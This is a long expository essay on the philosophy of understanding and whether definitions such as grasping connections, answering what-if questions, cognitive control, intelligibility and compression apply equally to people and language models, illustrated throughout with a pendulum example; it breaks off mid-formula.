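# What it is to understand something, and whether the same definitions fit people and machines

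## What the question is and why the word causes trouble

A person understands something when they can see how it works, what it means or why it happened, beyond knowing that it is so. People say they understand theorems, car engines, the US Civil War, jokes and one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), some scholars of ancient philosophy think "understanding" is a better translation of *episteme*, the state that Plato and Aristotle prized, than the usual "knowledge". Modern philosophers wrote mostly about knowledge and returned to understanding only near the end of the twentieth century. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer exam questions, write proofs and hold conversations, so whether they understand any of it has become a practical question.

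The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided" over whether large language models understand what they read and write. Keyon Vafa, a Harvard researcher who tests them, told the Harvard Gazette in *Does AI understand?* that there is "definitely no consensus" even on what it would mean for something to understand. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) states flatly that "Fluent output is not understanding", arguing that people take part in shared practices and models do not. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026) says the answer depends on the criteria one picks. Much of the disagreement is indeed about the word. Two people can agree on everything a program does, and on how it does it, and still disagree about whether it understands.

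### A system, a target and a relation

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) makes the dispute more precise by treating understanding as a relation between a system, S, and a target, T. A complete claim about understanding therefore has to state who or what understands, what it understands, and what must hold between the two for the word to apply.

The claim "Language models understand language" is vague about both the system and what it understands. The system might be the whole class of such programs, one particular trained program, that program with internet access, or the program and its human user together. Chen and colleagues compare these, respectively, to the human species, the graduates of one language institute, a graduate with pencil and paper, and the scientific community, which might understand something that no single member does. "Language" could mean the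 meanings of words or the syntax of English, and a program could do well on one and badly on the other.

Most of the trouble comes from the relation. Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP holds a table of measured distances and returns the entry for the time in question. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula ignores air resistance, so EQUATION scores lower on their imagined test, 76% against LOOK-UP's 83%. A fictional Dr Benchmark thinks LOOK-UP understands falling objects better because of its score. Dr Decode thinks EQUATION does, because its internal workings capture how distance depends on time. Neither has a fact wrong, but they disagree about whether a good score *is* understanding or only evidence of it.

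Dr Benchmark could still come to favour EQUATION by choosing a harder test. Suppose the table covers only whole seconds and someone asks about 2.5 seconds. EQUATION returns roughly 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP has no entry to return.

Chen and colleagues call an account model-based if it defines understanding by what a system has inside, and ability-based if it defines understanding by what the system can do. Both accounts have known weaknesses, which show up in people too. Someone's brain might encode Newton's law of gravitation while the person keeps misapplying it, and few of us would say that person understands the law. Good performance can come from practising the exact questions on the test. One can add a requirement to either account about history (the system must have got its model or ability through some suitable contact with the thing understood) or about experience (understanding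 must involve feeling something). Chen and colleagues do not choose among these options, but they argue that people who don't state their choice will misunderstand each other.

### Why, how, a subject, a sentence

The word "understand" covers several different things even when applied only to people. Someone who traces a house fire to the faulty wiring that caused it understands why the house burned down, but someone who blames an arsonist does not, even if their explanation is coherent. Most philosophers accept this much, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*.

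Understanding *how* is more ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* distinguishes knowing how to do something, such as playing the piano or walking, from knowing facts and from knowing a person. Understanding how a machine works is different from all three, and skill does not require it. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives the example that most people do not understand car engines but still drive safely.

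One can also understand a whole subject, such as chemistry or the American presidency. Philosophers call this objectual understanding. The philosopher Stephen Grimm, who co-wrote *Machine understanding*, describes its object as a system whose parts depend on one another. Baumberger, in *Types of understanding*, argues that understanding a subject and understanding why something happened cannot be reduced to each other. A person may know exactly why one reaction went wrong but know little other chemistry.

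Understanding a sentence is a further case, which philosophers of knowledge usually leave to philosophers of language. *What does it mean to understand language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to think it is less simple than it looks. A reader can finish the sentence "More people have been to Russia than I have" before noticing that it makes no sense. Another example describes a man transferring wet glue from one piece of wood to another. The reader might picture a knife scraping the glue off, the two pieces pressing together, or nothing at all. Casto and colleagues distinguish shallow understanding, in which the reader recognises the words and works out how they combine, from deep understanding, in which the reader builds a mental model of the situation.

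Casto and colleagues propose that the brain's language system does only the shallow part of understanding and passes information to other regions for the rest. They point out that the language regions respond about as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sensible sentence about walking a dog, and that severe damage to those regions can leave a person's grasp of concepts intact. Their paper is an opinion piece, and much of the hypothesis has yet to be tested directly, but the distinction is useful without the neuroscience. They note that shallow understanding may be enough for exchanging pleasantries with a receptionist or half-listening to a spouse, and they compare it to what an early language model such as GPT-2 has.

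### Knowledge, the feeling of understanding and consciousness

A student who memorises facts from a textbook may know a lot and understand very little. A person can know a single fact, such as that it is raining, without knowing why it is raining or what rain is. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard gives the example of someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's pull causes the tides. She now knows the cause, but we would expect her to keep asking questions until she sees how the pull makes the water rise and fall.

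Not everyone agrees that this separates understanding from knowledge. Peter Lipton held that understanding is "simply more knowledge: knowledge of causes", and Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge?*, reports that most philosophers of science agree that it is a kind of knowledge. Lipton's view can account for the tides case, since the questioner may just lack further knowledge about how the pull works. Understanding also doesn't always take many new facts. Hearing that the tumble-dryer is unplugged is enough to understand why it won't start, but only for someone who already has some idea of what plugs do, so on either view an isolated fact gives little understanding by itself.

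Understanding also seems compatible with errors that would rule out knowledge. A central claim of Copernicus's theory, that the Earth travels around the sun in a circle, is false, but Catherine Elgin argues that he still understood the planets better than Ptolemy's followers did. Jonathan Kvanvig disagrees and allows false beliefs only about peripheral parts of a subject. The dispute matters for machines because people often cite a model's mistakes as proof that it understands nothing. Mistakes alone don't prove that on Elgin's view, or even on Kvanvig's.

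Feeling that you understand something is different from understanding it. Carl Hempel, who did much to shape the modern theory of explanation, worried that a bad explanation can satisfy a listener completely, and conspiracy theories often do. Henk de Regt later argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. People often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift, but turn out to be badly wrong when questioned. People can also see understanding in others where there is none. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a simple conversation program called ELIZA, and users credited it with understanding despite his efforts to explain that it had none. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) traces the present temptation to infer thought from coherent writing back to this "Eliza effect". So neither a speaker's sense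 of understanding nor a listener's impression of it is strong evidence that the speaker understands.

Consciousness is harder to set aside. Philosophers used to dismiss the idea that understanding requires it, but some now think that conscious imagining contributes to understanding. Anyone can learn that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth, but seeing the two represented by a bowling ball and a peppercorn seems to add something. Similarly, a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is means more than that the girl lacks a definition. Chen and colleagues suggest that a person may be able to build the right inner model of love only by going through it. The experience would then be a cause of the understanding, and the model would be the understanding itself. There is no widely accepted way to measure experience, so if a definition makes consciousness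 part of understanding, we cannot test whether machines meet it. Whether a system is conscious and whether it understands pendulums are best treated as separate questions until someone shows that the second depends on the first.

### Everyday signs of understanding

When people outside philosophy say that someone really understands something, they tend to rely on a few criteria. A pendulum can illustrate all of them.

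- The person has a simplifying insight: for small swings, the time a pendulum takes depends on its length and on gravity, and the weight at the end makes almost no difference.
- They see connections, for instance that a clock with a metal pendulum runs slow in hot weather because the rod gets longer.
- They notice generalisations. Much the same rule covers a child's swing and a load hanging from a crane.
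- They can predict roughly what will happen without working it out in full: a string four times as long takes about twice as long to swing.
- They can answer what-if questions, meaning questions about how the thing would behave if some part of it were different. On the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, each swing would take about two and a half times as long.

Each of these comes in degrees. A pupil may have the insight about weight and still get the Moon wrong, or predict well for small swings and badly for wide ones. Mental models also vary in depth. On a view that goes back to Philip Kitcher, someone with Newton's laws of motion has a deeper model of the planets than someone with only Kepler's laws, because Kepler's laws follow from Newton's. Daniel Wilkenfeld thinks the standard also depends on the company, so he would grant understanding to a student in an introductory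 history class and withhold it from the same student in a room full of historians. J. Adam Carter replies that the student understands just as much in either room, but less than the historians do. Carter's description is easier to work with because it lets us compare how much different people and machines understand.

### Language models, tools and harnesses

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the steps. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words or fragments ("unhappiness" might become "un", "h" and "appiness"), and turns each token into a list of numbers. The network passes these lists through many layers, which adjust each list based on the others, so that "bat" loses its animal associations if "baseball" came earlier. It then assigns a probability to every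 possible next token. Each step depends on the network's weights, which are numbers that start out random. In training, the developers run huge amounts of text through the network and adjust the weights to make the actual next token more probable. They then train it further on examples of carrying out instructions, on human raters' preferences between answers, and on problems where the model produces a chain of intermediate text before it answers. Many current models also handle images and audio.

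Critics often argue that the first objective, continuing text, is too simple to have produced anything as elaborate as understanding. Keller and Eisenmann reply that evolution's "objectives" of survival and reproduction are just as simple, yet they have produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. The analogy shows that we can't tell from the training objective alone whether a model understands.

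On its own, a model turns input into output and stops. A harness is the software around it that lets it do more. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines it as the loop that calls the model, handles its tool calls and determines when to stop. When the model writes a request, such as to search the web or run a calculation, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next, and the cycle repeats. The harness also manages memory. HatchWorks AI's *Claude Agent Harness* distinguishes short-term memory, the text currently available to the model, from long-term memory, a saved record that lets work resume later. The same model can behave very differently in two harnesses, so Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats any test of an "agent" as a test of the model and harness together. In the terms of Chen and colleagues,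 an agent is a trained system with resources at hand, and its human counterpart is a person with a notebook, a library and a calculator.

### One standard for people and machines

It is easy to define understanding for machines alone. *Semantic Knowledge Technologies* (2026) defines a machine's understanding of a statement as the degree to which it can do five measurable things: check the statement against what it already holds, connect its terms to known entities, derive consequences with every step traceable to the premises, act on it by running the relevant computations, and identify the limits of what it holds, refusing questions outside them. This is clear and probably useful as an engineering specification, but it gives strange results when applied to people. Hardly anyone can trace all their inferences back to premises, and people who overestimate their grasp of helicopters fail the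 fifth test. So either people understand very few statements, or understanding does not require traceable derivation.

That suggests a rule of fairness: a criterion of understanding counts only if whoever proposes it applies it to people in the same way and accepts the result. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of measuring machines against an imaginary human without the usual lapses. For example, Vafa and his colleagues trained a model on street directions in Manhattan. It gave accurate routes 99% of the time, but the map implied by those routes contained invented roads and leaps across Central Park. Vafa concludes that the model had no real conception of Manhattan. He may well be right, but using the result to separate machines from people would also require reconstructing the maps implied by New Yorkers' directions. Keller and Eisenmann similarly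 criticize researchers who infer from a model's failure on some task that it lacks the ability entirely, when such abilities also vary widely among humans.

The rule also applies to enthusiasts. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam. Such a score is good evidence that a law graduate understands the law, because graduates who score that well usually also have relevant experience and can handle new cases. Chen and colleagues warn that the same inference may fail for a model whose high score doesn't come with that experience and ability. A fair comparison uses the same criterion for people and machines, but it may need different tests to find out who meets it.

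Some criteria apply equally to people and machines but remain in dispute. The Harvard philosopher Cheryl Chen says that genuine understanding requires being "embedded in the world" in a way that ChatGPT is not. If that meant direct contact with the thing understood, no living historian would understand Napoleon, who is now known only through a long chain of other people's words. Some philosophers argue that this chain extends through the training text to the model. Their critics require only some sensory contact with the world, or an intention to communicate. People meet those conditions, and a model that has only ever processed text lacks the first. The critics can therefore apply their criterion evenly, but they still need an argument that understanding a war, a proof or a pendulum depends on it.

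## Seeing connections and predicting without calculating: the philosophers' definitions

A pendulum is a convenient target for comparing definitions of understanding, because its physics fits on one line. For small swings, the time it takes to swing out and back is

T = 2π√(L/g)

where L is the length of the string in metres and g is the acceleration due to gravity. On Earth g is about 9.8 metres per second squared, so a one-metre pendulum takes about 2.0 seconds. The formula accounts for the familiar rules of thumb: a string four times as long doubles the time because the square root of four is two, and the mass of the bob (the weight at the end) makes no difference because mass does not appear. On the Moon, where g is about 1.62, the one-metre pendulum takes about 4.9 seconds.

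The formula comes from a short argument. Gravity pulls the bob back along its arc with a force of mg sin θ, where m is the bob's mass and θ is the angle between the string and the vertical. Force equals mass times acceleration, so m appears on both sides of the equation and cancels. Gravity pulls harder on a heavier bob, but the bob is harder to move in the same proportion. For small angles, sin θ nearly equals θ, so the pull is proportional to how far the bob has swung out. Anything that moves under such a pull repeats its motion in a fixed time.

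Suppose three people can all tell you the period of a one-metre pendulum. Tom has a printed table of periods measured on Earth, for lengths up to two metres. Sam has a program that takes the length, mass, gravity and starting angle, simulates the swing in steps of a thousandth of a second, and reports the period. He can run it but has never looked at the physics. Ruth has no equipment, but she sees that the period grows with the square root of the length and why the mass doesn't affect it. Most people would say Ruth understands pendulums best. Philosophers have several accounts of what she has that Tom and Sam lack.

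### Grasping connections

Jonathan Kvanvig holds that understanding a subject means grasping which pieces of information about it explain others, follow from others or make others likely. He was looking for something more valuable than knowledge. In his best-known example, a woman can correctly answer any question about how the Comanche came to dominate the southern plains of North America. Kvanvig thinks she understands that history even if her information was accurate only by luck, although many philosophers think such luck would prevent her from knowing it.

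Elgin credits Copernicus with understanding despite his errors. She holds this view because science relies on descriptions that are strictly false. For example, the pendulum formula assumes a weightless string, a bob with all its mass at one point, no air and tiny swings. No real pendulum meets these conditions, but the formula still helps people understand real pendulums.

Tom does badly on the connection account. His table lists periods of 1.0 seconds for a 25-centimetre string and 2.0 seconds for a one-metre string, but these are separate facts to him unless he notices the pattern. Ruth can connect the length, gravity and the absence of mass from the formula to one another and to the forces on the bob.

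The account has trouble with people whose beliefs fit together but are wrong. Someone might believe that heavy bobs swing faster, connect this to stones falling faster than feathers, and take the heavy bobs in grandfather clocks as confirmation. He has connected his beliefs, but the central connection, between a bob's weight and its speed, does not exist. Kvanvig and Elgin both require the important connections to be real.

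Philosophers also have no agreed answer to what "grasping" is, as Stuart points out in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, but several explain it as an ability. Grimm connects it to working out how things would differ if something changed, and Michael Strevens connects it to being very good at tasks that involve the thing grasped. Elgin wrote that understanding involves "being able to draw inferences, raise questions, frame potentially fruitful inquiries". If grasping a connection means being able to do something with it, the account still needs to state what the person must be able to do.

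### Answering what-if questions

On James Woodward's theory of causal explanation, a good explanation lets its user answer what-if questions. He wanted to fix a problem with Hempel's older theory, on which explaining something means deriving it from laws of nature. The pendulum formula also lets you derive the length of the string from the period. If a pendulum on Earth has a period of 2.0 seconds, its string is about one metre long. The derivation is valid, but the period does not explain why the string is that long. Woodward asks what would happen if someone changed one of the quantities. If you shorten the string, the period changes. If you change the period in some other way, such as by taking the pendulum to the Moon, the string stays the same length. So the length explains the period, but not the other way round.

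Some what-if questions change a quantity already in the equations, and others introduce something from outside. *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a weight on a spring, where one can ask what happens if the spring is stiffer or if it breaks. For the pendulum, one could ask about a longer string or a magnet under the bob.

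Tom's table can't answer questions about changes in gravity, because he took all his measurements on Earth. Sam is the hard case for this account, because he may outscore Ruth. If a pendulum on a one-metre string starts 60 degrees from the vertical, his simulator correctly gives a period of about 2.15 seconds, while the small-swing formula still gives 2.0. Ruth may know that the formula fails for wide swings, but she can't easily work out the correct figure. If understanding depends on how many what-if questions someone gets right, Sam with his simulator understands pendulums better than she does.

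A defender could accept that and say that Sam and the simulator together understand pendulums, even though Sam alone does not. Or the defender could require Sam to see for himself why the answers come out as they do, but that brings back the idea of grasping, which the what-if questions were supposed to replace. Mathematics raises a different difficulty, because nobody can intervene to stop 13 from being prime. It is therefore unclear which what-if questions a person should be able to answer if they understand why 13 is prime.

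### Hills and cognitive control

Alison Hills's *Understanding Why* (2016) gives the most specific list of what someone who understands can do. Her interest in the subject came partly from ethics, where a person can learn from a trustworthy friend that an act is wrong, and why, but be unable to work out whether a slightly different act would be wrong too. Hills thinks such a person has knowledge but lacks "cognitive control" over the reasons.

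Take a pendulum that has slowed down because someone replaced its string with one four times as long. On Hills's account, a person who understands why it slowed down can, in suitable circumstances, do six things:

- follow another person's explanation of why it slowed down;
- explain it in their own words;
- conclude from the fact that the string is longer that the pendulum will be slower;
- draw the right conclusion in a similar case, for instance that a string nine times as long triples the period;
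- pick out the longer string as the reason when told that the pendulum has slowed down;
- find the right reason in a similar case, such as a pendulum clock that loses time near the equator because gravity is slightly weaker there.

Tom can do little of this. Sam can draw the conclusions with his simulator's help, but he can't explain them in his own words beyond reporting what the program does.

How strict Hills's list is depends on how different a "similar case" may be. Suppose a student has memorised the formula and the sentence "mass makes no difference". She can pass all six tests on pendulums. But when a weight bobs up and down on a spring, a heavier weight moves more slowly, because the spring, unlike gravity, does not pull harder on a heavier object, so the mass no longer cancels. Moving the spring to the Moon leaves its period the same. Ruth can work out both facts from what she knows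 about the pendulum, while the student will probably get both wrong. Hills's list therefore separates Ruth from the student if the similar cases include springs, but not if they include only other pendulums.

People who have a skill but can't explain it are a harder problem. A clockmaker may always know how much to shorten a pendulum but be unable to say why. Hills could reply that the clockmaker understands how to adjust clocks but not why the adjustment works. But scientists often have this kind of skill too. Stuart cites Poliseli, who studied ecologists for four years and found that researchers often develop the relevant skills before anyone has spelled out the method. If those ecologists understood what they were doing, some kinds of understanding don't require being able to explain what you understand in words.

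### Intelligible theories

*A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, by the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks (2003), starts from the history of physics. Lord Kelvin judged whether he understood something by whether he could build a mechanical model of it. Erwin Schrödinger wanted to be able to visualise it. Others have looked for causes, or for a few principles that unify many facts. De Regt and Dieks wanted a definition that fits how scientists work without implying that most of these people were mistaken. They treat pictures, mechanisms and unifying principles as tools that help different scientists use a theory.

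Their account has one criterion for understanding a phenomenon and another for the intelligibility of a theory. De Regt's later version of the first requires an explanation that fits the evidence, does not contradict itself and draws on an intelligible theory. Under the second, a theory is intelligible if scientists in a given context can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations. De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, adds that the theory need not be true, so scientists can understand things through idealised or fictional models.

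Ruth passes easily. She can tell at a glance that a longer string means a slower swing, that quadrupling the length doubles the period, and that a pendulum swings more slowly on the Moon. Tom has no theory. Sam has one in his program, but he can't see its consequences until he runs the program. He could improve by plotting the period against the length for fifty runs. He would see a curve that rises steeply and then flattens, and he might soon be able to guess the next result. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the same point about data visualisation, which can make a model easier to reason about even if it adds no new explanation.

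A person can reason well with a theory and still find it unacceptable. Christiaan Huygens, who worked out the pendulum formula in the seventeenth century, could follow Newton's arguments and judge them, yet he thought that Newton's attraction across empty space was absurd. By the second criterion, Newton's theory was intelligible to Huygens, though he would have denied this. De Regt and Dieks might answer that he understood what the theory implied and only doubted that it was true. That reply is reasonable, but it leaves less of a role for the values and worldviews that their historical examples emphasise.

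Others have objected that the second criterion is too narrow. *Technological Understanding* (De Jong and De Haro, 2025) reports Mieke Boon's argument that a theory can be intelligible to people who can use it to reason about relevant problems, even if they can't foresee its consequences at a glance.

### What "without exact calculation" measures

Avoiding calculation can't be part of what understanding is, so the phrase "without exact calculation" may only reflect how slowly people do arithmetic. Suppose Ruth receives an implant that works out any pendulum's period instantly and exactly. She would never again need to estimate, but she would understand pendulums no less than before.

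Predicting without calculating is a good test of understanding in people. Hardly anyone can solve the equations of motion in their head, so when a person immediately gives the right answer about a new pendulum, we can infer that they see how the quantities depend on one another. We can't infer this when a computer gives the same answer, because it may have done the calculation.

Some writers think the tie to human limits is deliberate and correct. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) cites the philosopher Angela Potochnik's view that science aims at understanding for limited human minds, which would mean that the criterion isn't flawed just because it reflects what people find hard. The paper also argues that human understanding has practical value, because people who understand the subject have to check AI systems' work until someone can independently confirm that the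 systems are reliable. That is a reason to want human understanding, but it leaves open whether a machine that calculates everything understands less.

De Regt's different reply is that intelligibility depends on context and skill. A theory is intelligible only to people with certain training, tools and purposes, and their skills determine which of its features they can use. Barman and colleagues, who include de Regt, also point out that he offers the criterion as sufficient but not necessary, and that it applies mainly to mathematical theories such as those in physics. So a system that calculates every answer might still understand, and some other sign might be a better test of whether it does.

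This reply removes the unfairness, but it could make the account too flexible. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of de Regt's *Understanding Scientific Understanding* raises the worry of a "contextualist catchall", an account that relies so heavily on context that it explains little, although the reviewer thinks the criterion about calculation gives it some needed content. De Jong and De Haro answer a related worry by saying that the standards vary between scientific communities while the criterion stays fixed. That answer works if every community consists of people, but the fixed criterion may not apply to a machine.

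For a system that calculates easily, "calculation" in this phrase has to mean solving the pendulum's equation for particular numbers. The phrase can't rule out all internal arithmetic, because a language model does billions of multiplications to produce one word, such as "longer", and a human brain does a great deal of processing that the person never notices.

One way to test for understanding is to leave out the values needed for a calculation. Suppose someone asks, "A pendulum of unknown length hangs on an unknown planet. If I make the string four times as long, what happens to the period?" Sam has nothing to enter into his simulator. Ruth answers that the period doubles. A very fast machine could try a million random pendulums and find that the ratio is always two. It would then have found the general rule, and if it can use that rule on other problems, its speed at arithmetic is no reason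 to deny that it understands how the period depends on the length. It might still lack Ruth's explanation of why the ratio is always two.

Another option is to replace the reference to calculation with something broader, as De Jong and De Haro (2025) do for technology in *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment*. They count a device as intelligible to someone who can recognise the characteristic consequences of operating it without operating it. A person who understands a laser in this sense can say what the beam will do before switching it on. The equivalent for a pendulum would be predicting what it will do without running it or simulating it step by step. One can apply this test to a person or a machine.

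The original wording is also somewhat more convincing for harder problems, because machines have limits too. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) describes a computer search for the structure that ammonia takes under high pressure. The researchers expected a dense arrangement of ordinary ammonia molecules, NH₃, and found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄. They explained the result as spontaneous ionisation, a process familiar from acids and bases, and chemists can now apply the idea to other materials under pressure without simulating each one. This saves a lot of computation, and it would do so for a machine too.

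### Avigad: understanding as a bundle of abilities

Most of these accounts ultimately rely on abilities. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, argues that a theory of understanding needs nothing else, at least for mathematics. If a teacher says that a student understands complex analysis and you ask what she means, she will probably list the problems he can solve, the kinds of reasoning he can carry out and the theorems he can apply. Avigad concludes that when we say someone understands a concept, we are attributing a set of abilities to them. The set is vague and varies with context, so we can expect more of an expert than of a beginner.

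Avigad also thinks the theory can set aside whether the abilities belong to a student, a professor, a neural network, a program that follows explicit rules or a whole community of mathematicians. How each one exercises them is a matter for psychology, computer science or sociology. The theory therefore applies the same standard to people and machines.

The objection is that abilities are only symptoms of understanding, as a fever is a symptom of infection. John Bengson, for example, thinks that skilled action shows practical understanding, but that the understanding itself is an intellectual grasp of a method. If Tom had a much bigger table, with a billion entries for different lengths, masses, planets and starting angles, he could answer almost any practical question about pendulums as well as Ruth or better. If abilities are all there is to understanding, he would then seem to understand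 pendulums. Someone who thinks abilities are only symptoms can say that he has the abilities but doesn't understand pendulums.

Avigad's reply depends on describing abilities in enough detail. He treats an ability as a specification of a method that can use other methods, as adding long numbers uses adding single digits and keeping track of their places. Ruth's ability to predict a pendulum's period on the Moon draws on her ability to see where gravity enters the problem, which she can also use on springs. Tom's ability to read a table helps him only where the table has an entry. So Ruth and Tom have different abilities even if their answers about pendulums match.

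This is a good reply, but it partly concedes the objection, because how someone arrives at an answer now matters as well as whether the answer is right, and a list of correct answers may not show how they were reached. Avigad accepts this to some extent. He says his view is closer to accounts based on internal representations than to purely behavioural ones, as long as we consider the representations together with the processes that use them. But he rejects the further claim that those processes have to be human.

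### Tests for people and machines

Krenn and colleagues turned de Regt and Dieks's criteria into a test. They imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every particle physics experiment and the product of every chemical reaction. They argue that scientists would be glad to have it but would still want to understand how it reached its predictions. They put AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, in the same category. After surveying dozens of scientists who use computers in their research, they reported in 2022 finding no case of a machine gaining new scientific understanding by itself.

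They propose two conditions, either of which would be enough to show that a machine understands. The machine can recognise the characteristic consequences of a theory without exact calculation and use them in a new context, or it can pass its understanding on to a human expert. Their test combines these conditions. A teacher, who may be a person or a machine, explains a theory to a human student. A human referee then questions the teacher and the student separately. If the referee can't distinguish the quality of their explanations in a range of contexts, the teacher passes.

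Barman and colleagues point out that a teacher who understands the subject could fail the test because the student learns badly, while one who understands nothing could pass because the student's explanations may be exactly as wrong as the teacher's. Referees may also disagree, since the test has no set number of contexts to try and no criteria for a good explanation. To avoid mistaking poor teaching for poor understanding, Barman and colleagues would examine the teacher separately and examine the student before and after the lessons, with different questions on the same material.

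Their own proposal uses three kinds of questions to measure how well an agent understands a phenomenon. For the pendulum, a what-question might be "What is its period on Earth?", a why-question "Why is this pendulum slower than that one?", and a what-if question "What would happen on the Moon, or if the string broke?" Experts in each field would write the questions, give them different weights and keep the answers off the internet. They could also include questions that nobody can answer yet and score those once the answers are known.

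The "agent" can be a person, a machine or a person using a machine, and it may look facts up. Barman and colleagues argue that we already judge people this way, since teachers set exams rather than inspect their students' brains. They reject the assumption that a machine must work like a human to understand. The rule treats people and machines alike, although a high score may mean less for a machine than for a person, as with GPT-4 and the bar exam.

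Barman and colleagues also assume that anyone who can answer what-if questions should be able to answer why-questions. Sam is a problem for that assumption, because he can use his simulator to say what would happen to almost any pendulum, but if you ask him why the mass makes no difference, he can only say that he changed it and nothing happened. A follower of Woodward might accept that as a basic explanation, but Ruth's is clearly better because it also tells her when the mass will make a difference. It seems wise to score the three kinds of questions separately, since a single total could put Sam ahead of Ruth without showing what he is missing.

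### Stuart: skill that deserves credit

Stuart criticises Barman and colleagues for relying on abilities, which he thinks are the wrong thing to measure. Good eyesight is an ability, but better eyesight doesn't by itself give someone more understanding. A radiologist who has learned to spot tumours in X-rays does understand something. Stuart attributes this to her having a skill, which she learned through practice, uses on purpose and has some control over. He defines "pragmatic understanding" of a system as having the skills to manipulate it reliably to pursue one's goals, and being responsible for having gained those skills, so that one deserves praise for them.

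Stuart argues that no current AI system meets this definition, because responsibility requires awareness of what one is doing and control over it. AlphaFold outputs the structure of a protein but is not aware of what a protein is. He adds that explaining things and understanding theories also require some pragmatic understanding in many scientific cases, so machines would often lack those kinds of understanding too. They can still increase the understanding of scientists who use them as tools or collaborators. Stuart relies on what he takes to be the majority view among philosophers of AI, that machines can't be responsible. He acknowledges that this view is controversial and does not try to prove it. Barman and colleagues use a much weaker notion of an agent, which requires some autonomy, interaction and adaptability but no intentions.

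The requirement of praise also produces odd results for people. A prodigy who sees the square-root rule the first time she looks at a pendulum makes less effort than a classmate who needs a month, but few would say that she understands it less. Stuart accepts that understanding may earn no praise when the task is very easy, such as learning a new road sign, or when standards are so high that the skill counts as routine, such as a scientist's ability to read. He insists that even then the person must have a skill and not a mere ability. His argument about machines therefore depends more on intention and control than on effort. A lack of intention and control may be a good reason to withhold credit from a machine. But if a machine and a physicist could predict, explain and adjust pendulums equally well, it is hard to say what the physicist would understand about pendulums that the machine did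 not.

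## Simplifying insight and generalisation as compression

Ruth has far less information about pendulums than Tom has in his table, yet she can answer more questions. She has one formula and a short argument for it, and the argument also helps her with springs. Some philosophers think understanding consists of this kind of compression, so that people understand a subject to the extent that they can replace many separate facts with a few that yield the rest. This would explain two of the everyday signs of understanding. A simplifying insight lets you drop facts you would otherwise have to remember, and a generalisation replaces many facts with one. It also suggests that we can measure understanding by comparing how much there is to remember before and after an insight or generalisation.

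### Fewer facts to accept

Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, asked why learning that gases consist of molecules helps us understand them. Physicists can use the laws of mechanics to derive the Boyle–Charles law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. If they could derive nothing else, he argues, they would only have replaced one unexplained fact with another. But the same laws also let them derive Graham's law about how fast gases diffuse, how much heat it takes to warm a gas, the orbits of the planets and the fall of a stone. Friedman thinks science gives us understanding by reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept.

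Friedman holds that an explanation should leave us with fewer basic facts, however strange they are. He rejects the popular view that an explanation makes strange things familiar. Everyone is familiar with refrigerators, but few people know why they work, and physicists explain familiar things such as reflections using electromagnetic waves, which are much stranger.

Counting the facts is difficult because someone could join Graham's law to Kepler's laws with "and" and call the result a single law. Friedman replies that this "law" splits into parts that scientists can accept on separate evidence, so it still counts as several. He admits he has little to say about what makes evidence separate, and *Explanation = Unification?* (2022) argues that his use of separate evidence faces serious objections.

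Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, counts patterns of reasoning instead of laws. A pattern is an argument with blanks in it, plus instructions for filling the blanks and a record of which steps follow from which. Ruth's argument about the pendulum fits a pattern like this one:

1. When something moves a body of mass m away from its resting place, a force pulls it back with strength k for each metre it has moved.
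2. So the body swings back and forth with period T = 2π√(m/k).

For a weight on a spring, k is the stiffness of the spring, and the mass stays in the formula. For a pendulum making small swings, k is mg/L, so the mass cancels and the period is 2π√(L/g). For water sloshing in a U-shaped tube, the mass cancels again, and the period depends only on gravity and the length of the column of water. Someone who knows this pattern can work out all three periods with one argument, while Tom would need a separate table for each system.

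Kitcher rates a set of patterns more highly if it yields more conclusions and if its patterns are fewer and stricter. Strictness matters because a pattern made up entirely of blanks would fit every argument and explain nothing. He also forbids applying a pattern selectively, so someone who uses one to explain the path of Mars must accept the matching explanation for Venus. He gives no formula for weighing these factors, and allows that some cases may have no definite answer.

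### Counting in bits

Algorithmic information theory offers a common unit by measuring the information in a list as the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin, one of the field's founders, linked this measure to understanding in the slogan "comprehension is compression". A one-line program can print a million alternating 0s and 1s, but there is almost certainly no program for a million coin tosses that is much shorter than the list itself, so anyone who wants to reproduce them can do little better than memorise them.

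The philosopher Daniel Dennett used a similar idea to say when a pattern is real. On his account, as summarised in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026), a pattern in data is real if it has a description that is shorter than a list of the data and supports predictions much more reliable than chance.

Freeborn makes "shorter" precise with the principle of minimum description length. A hypothesis compresses some data if

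L(H) + L(D|H) < L(D)

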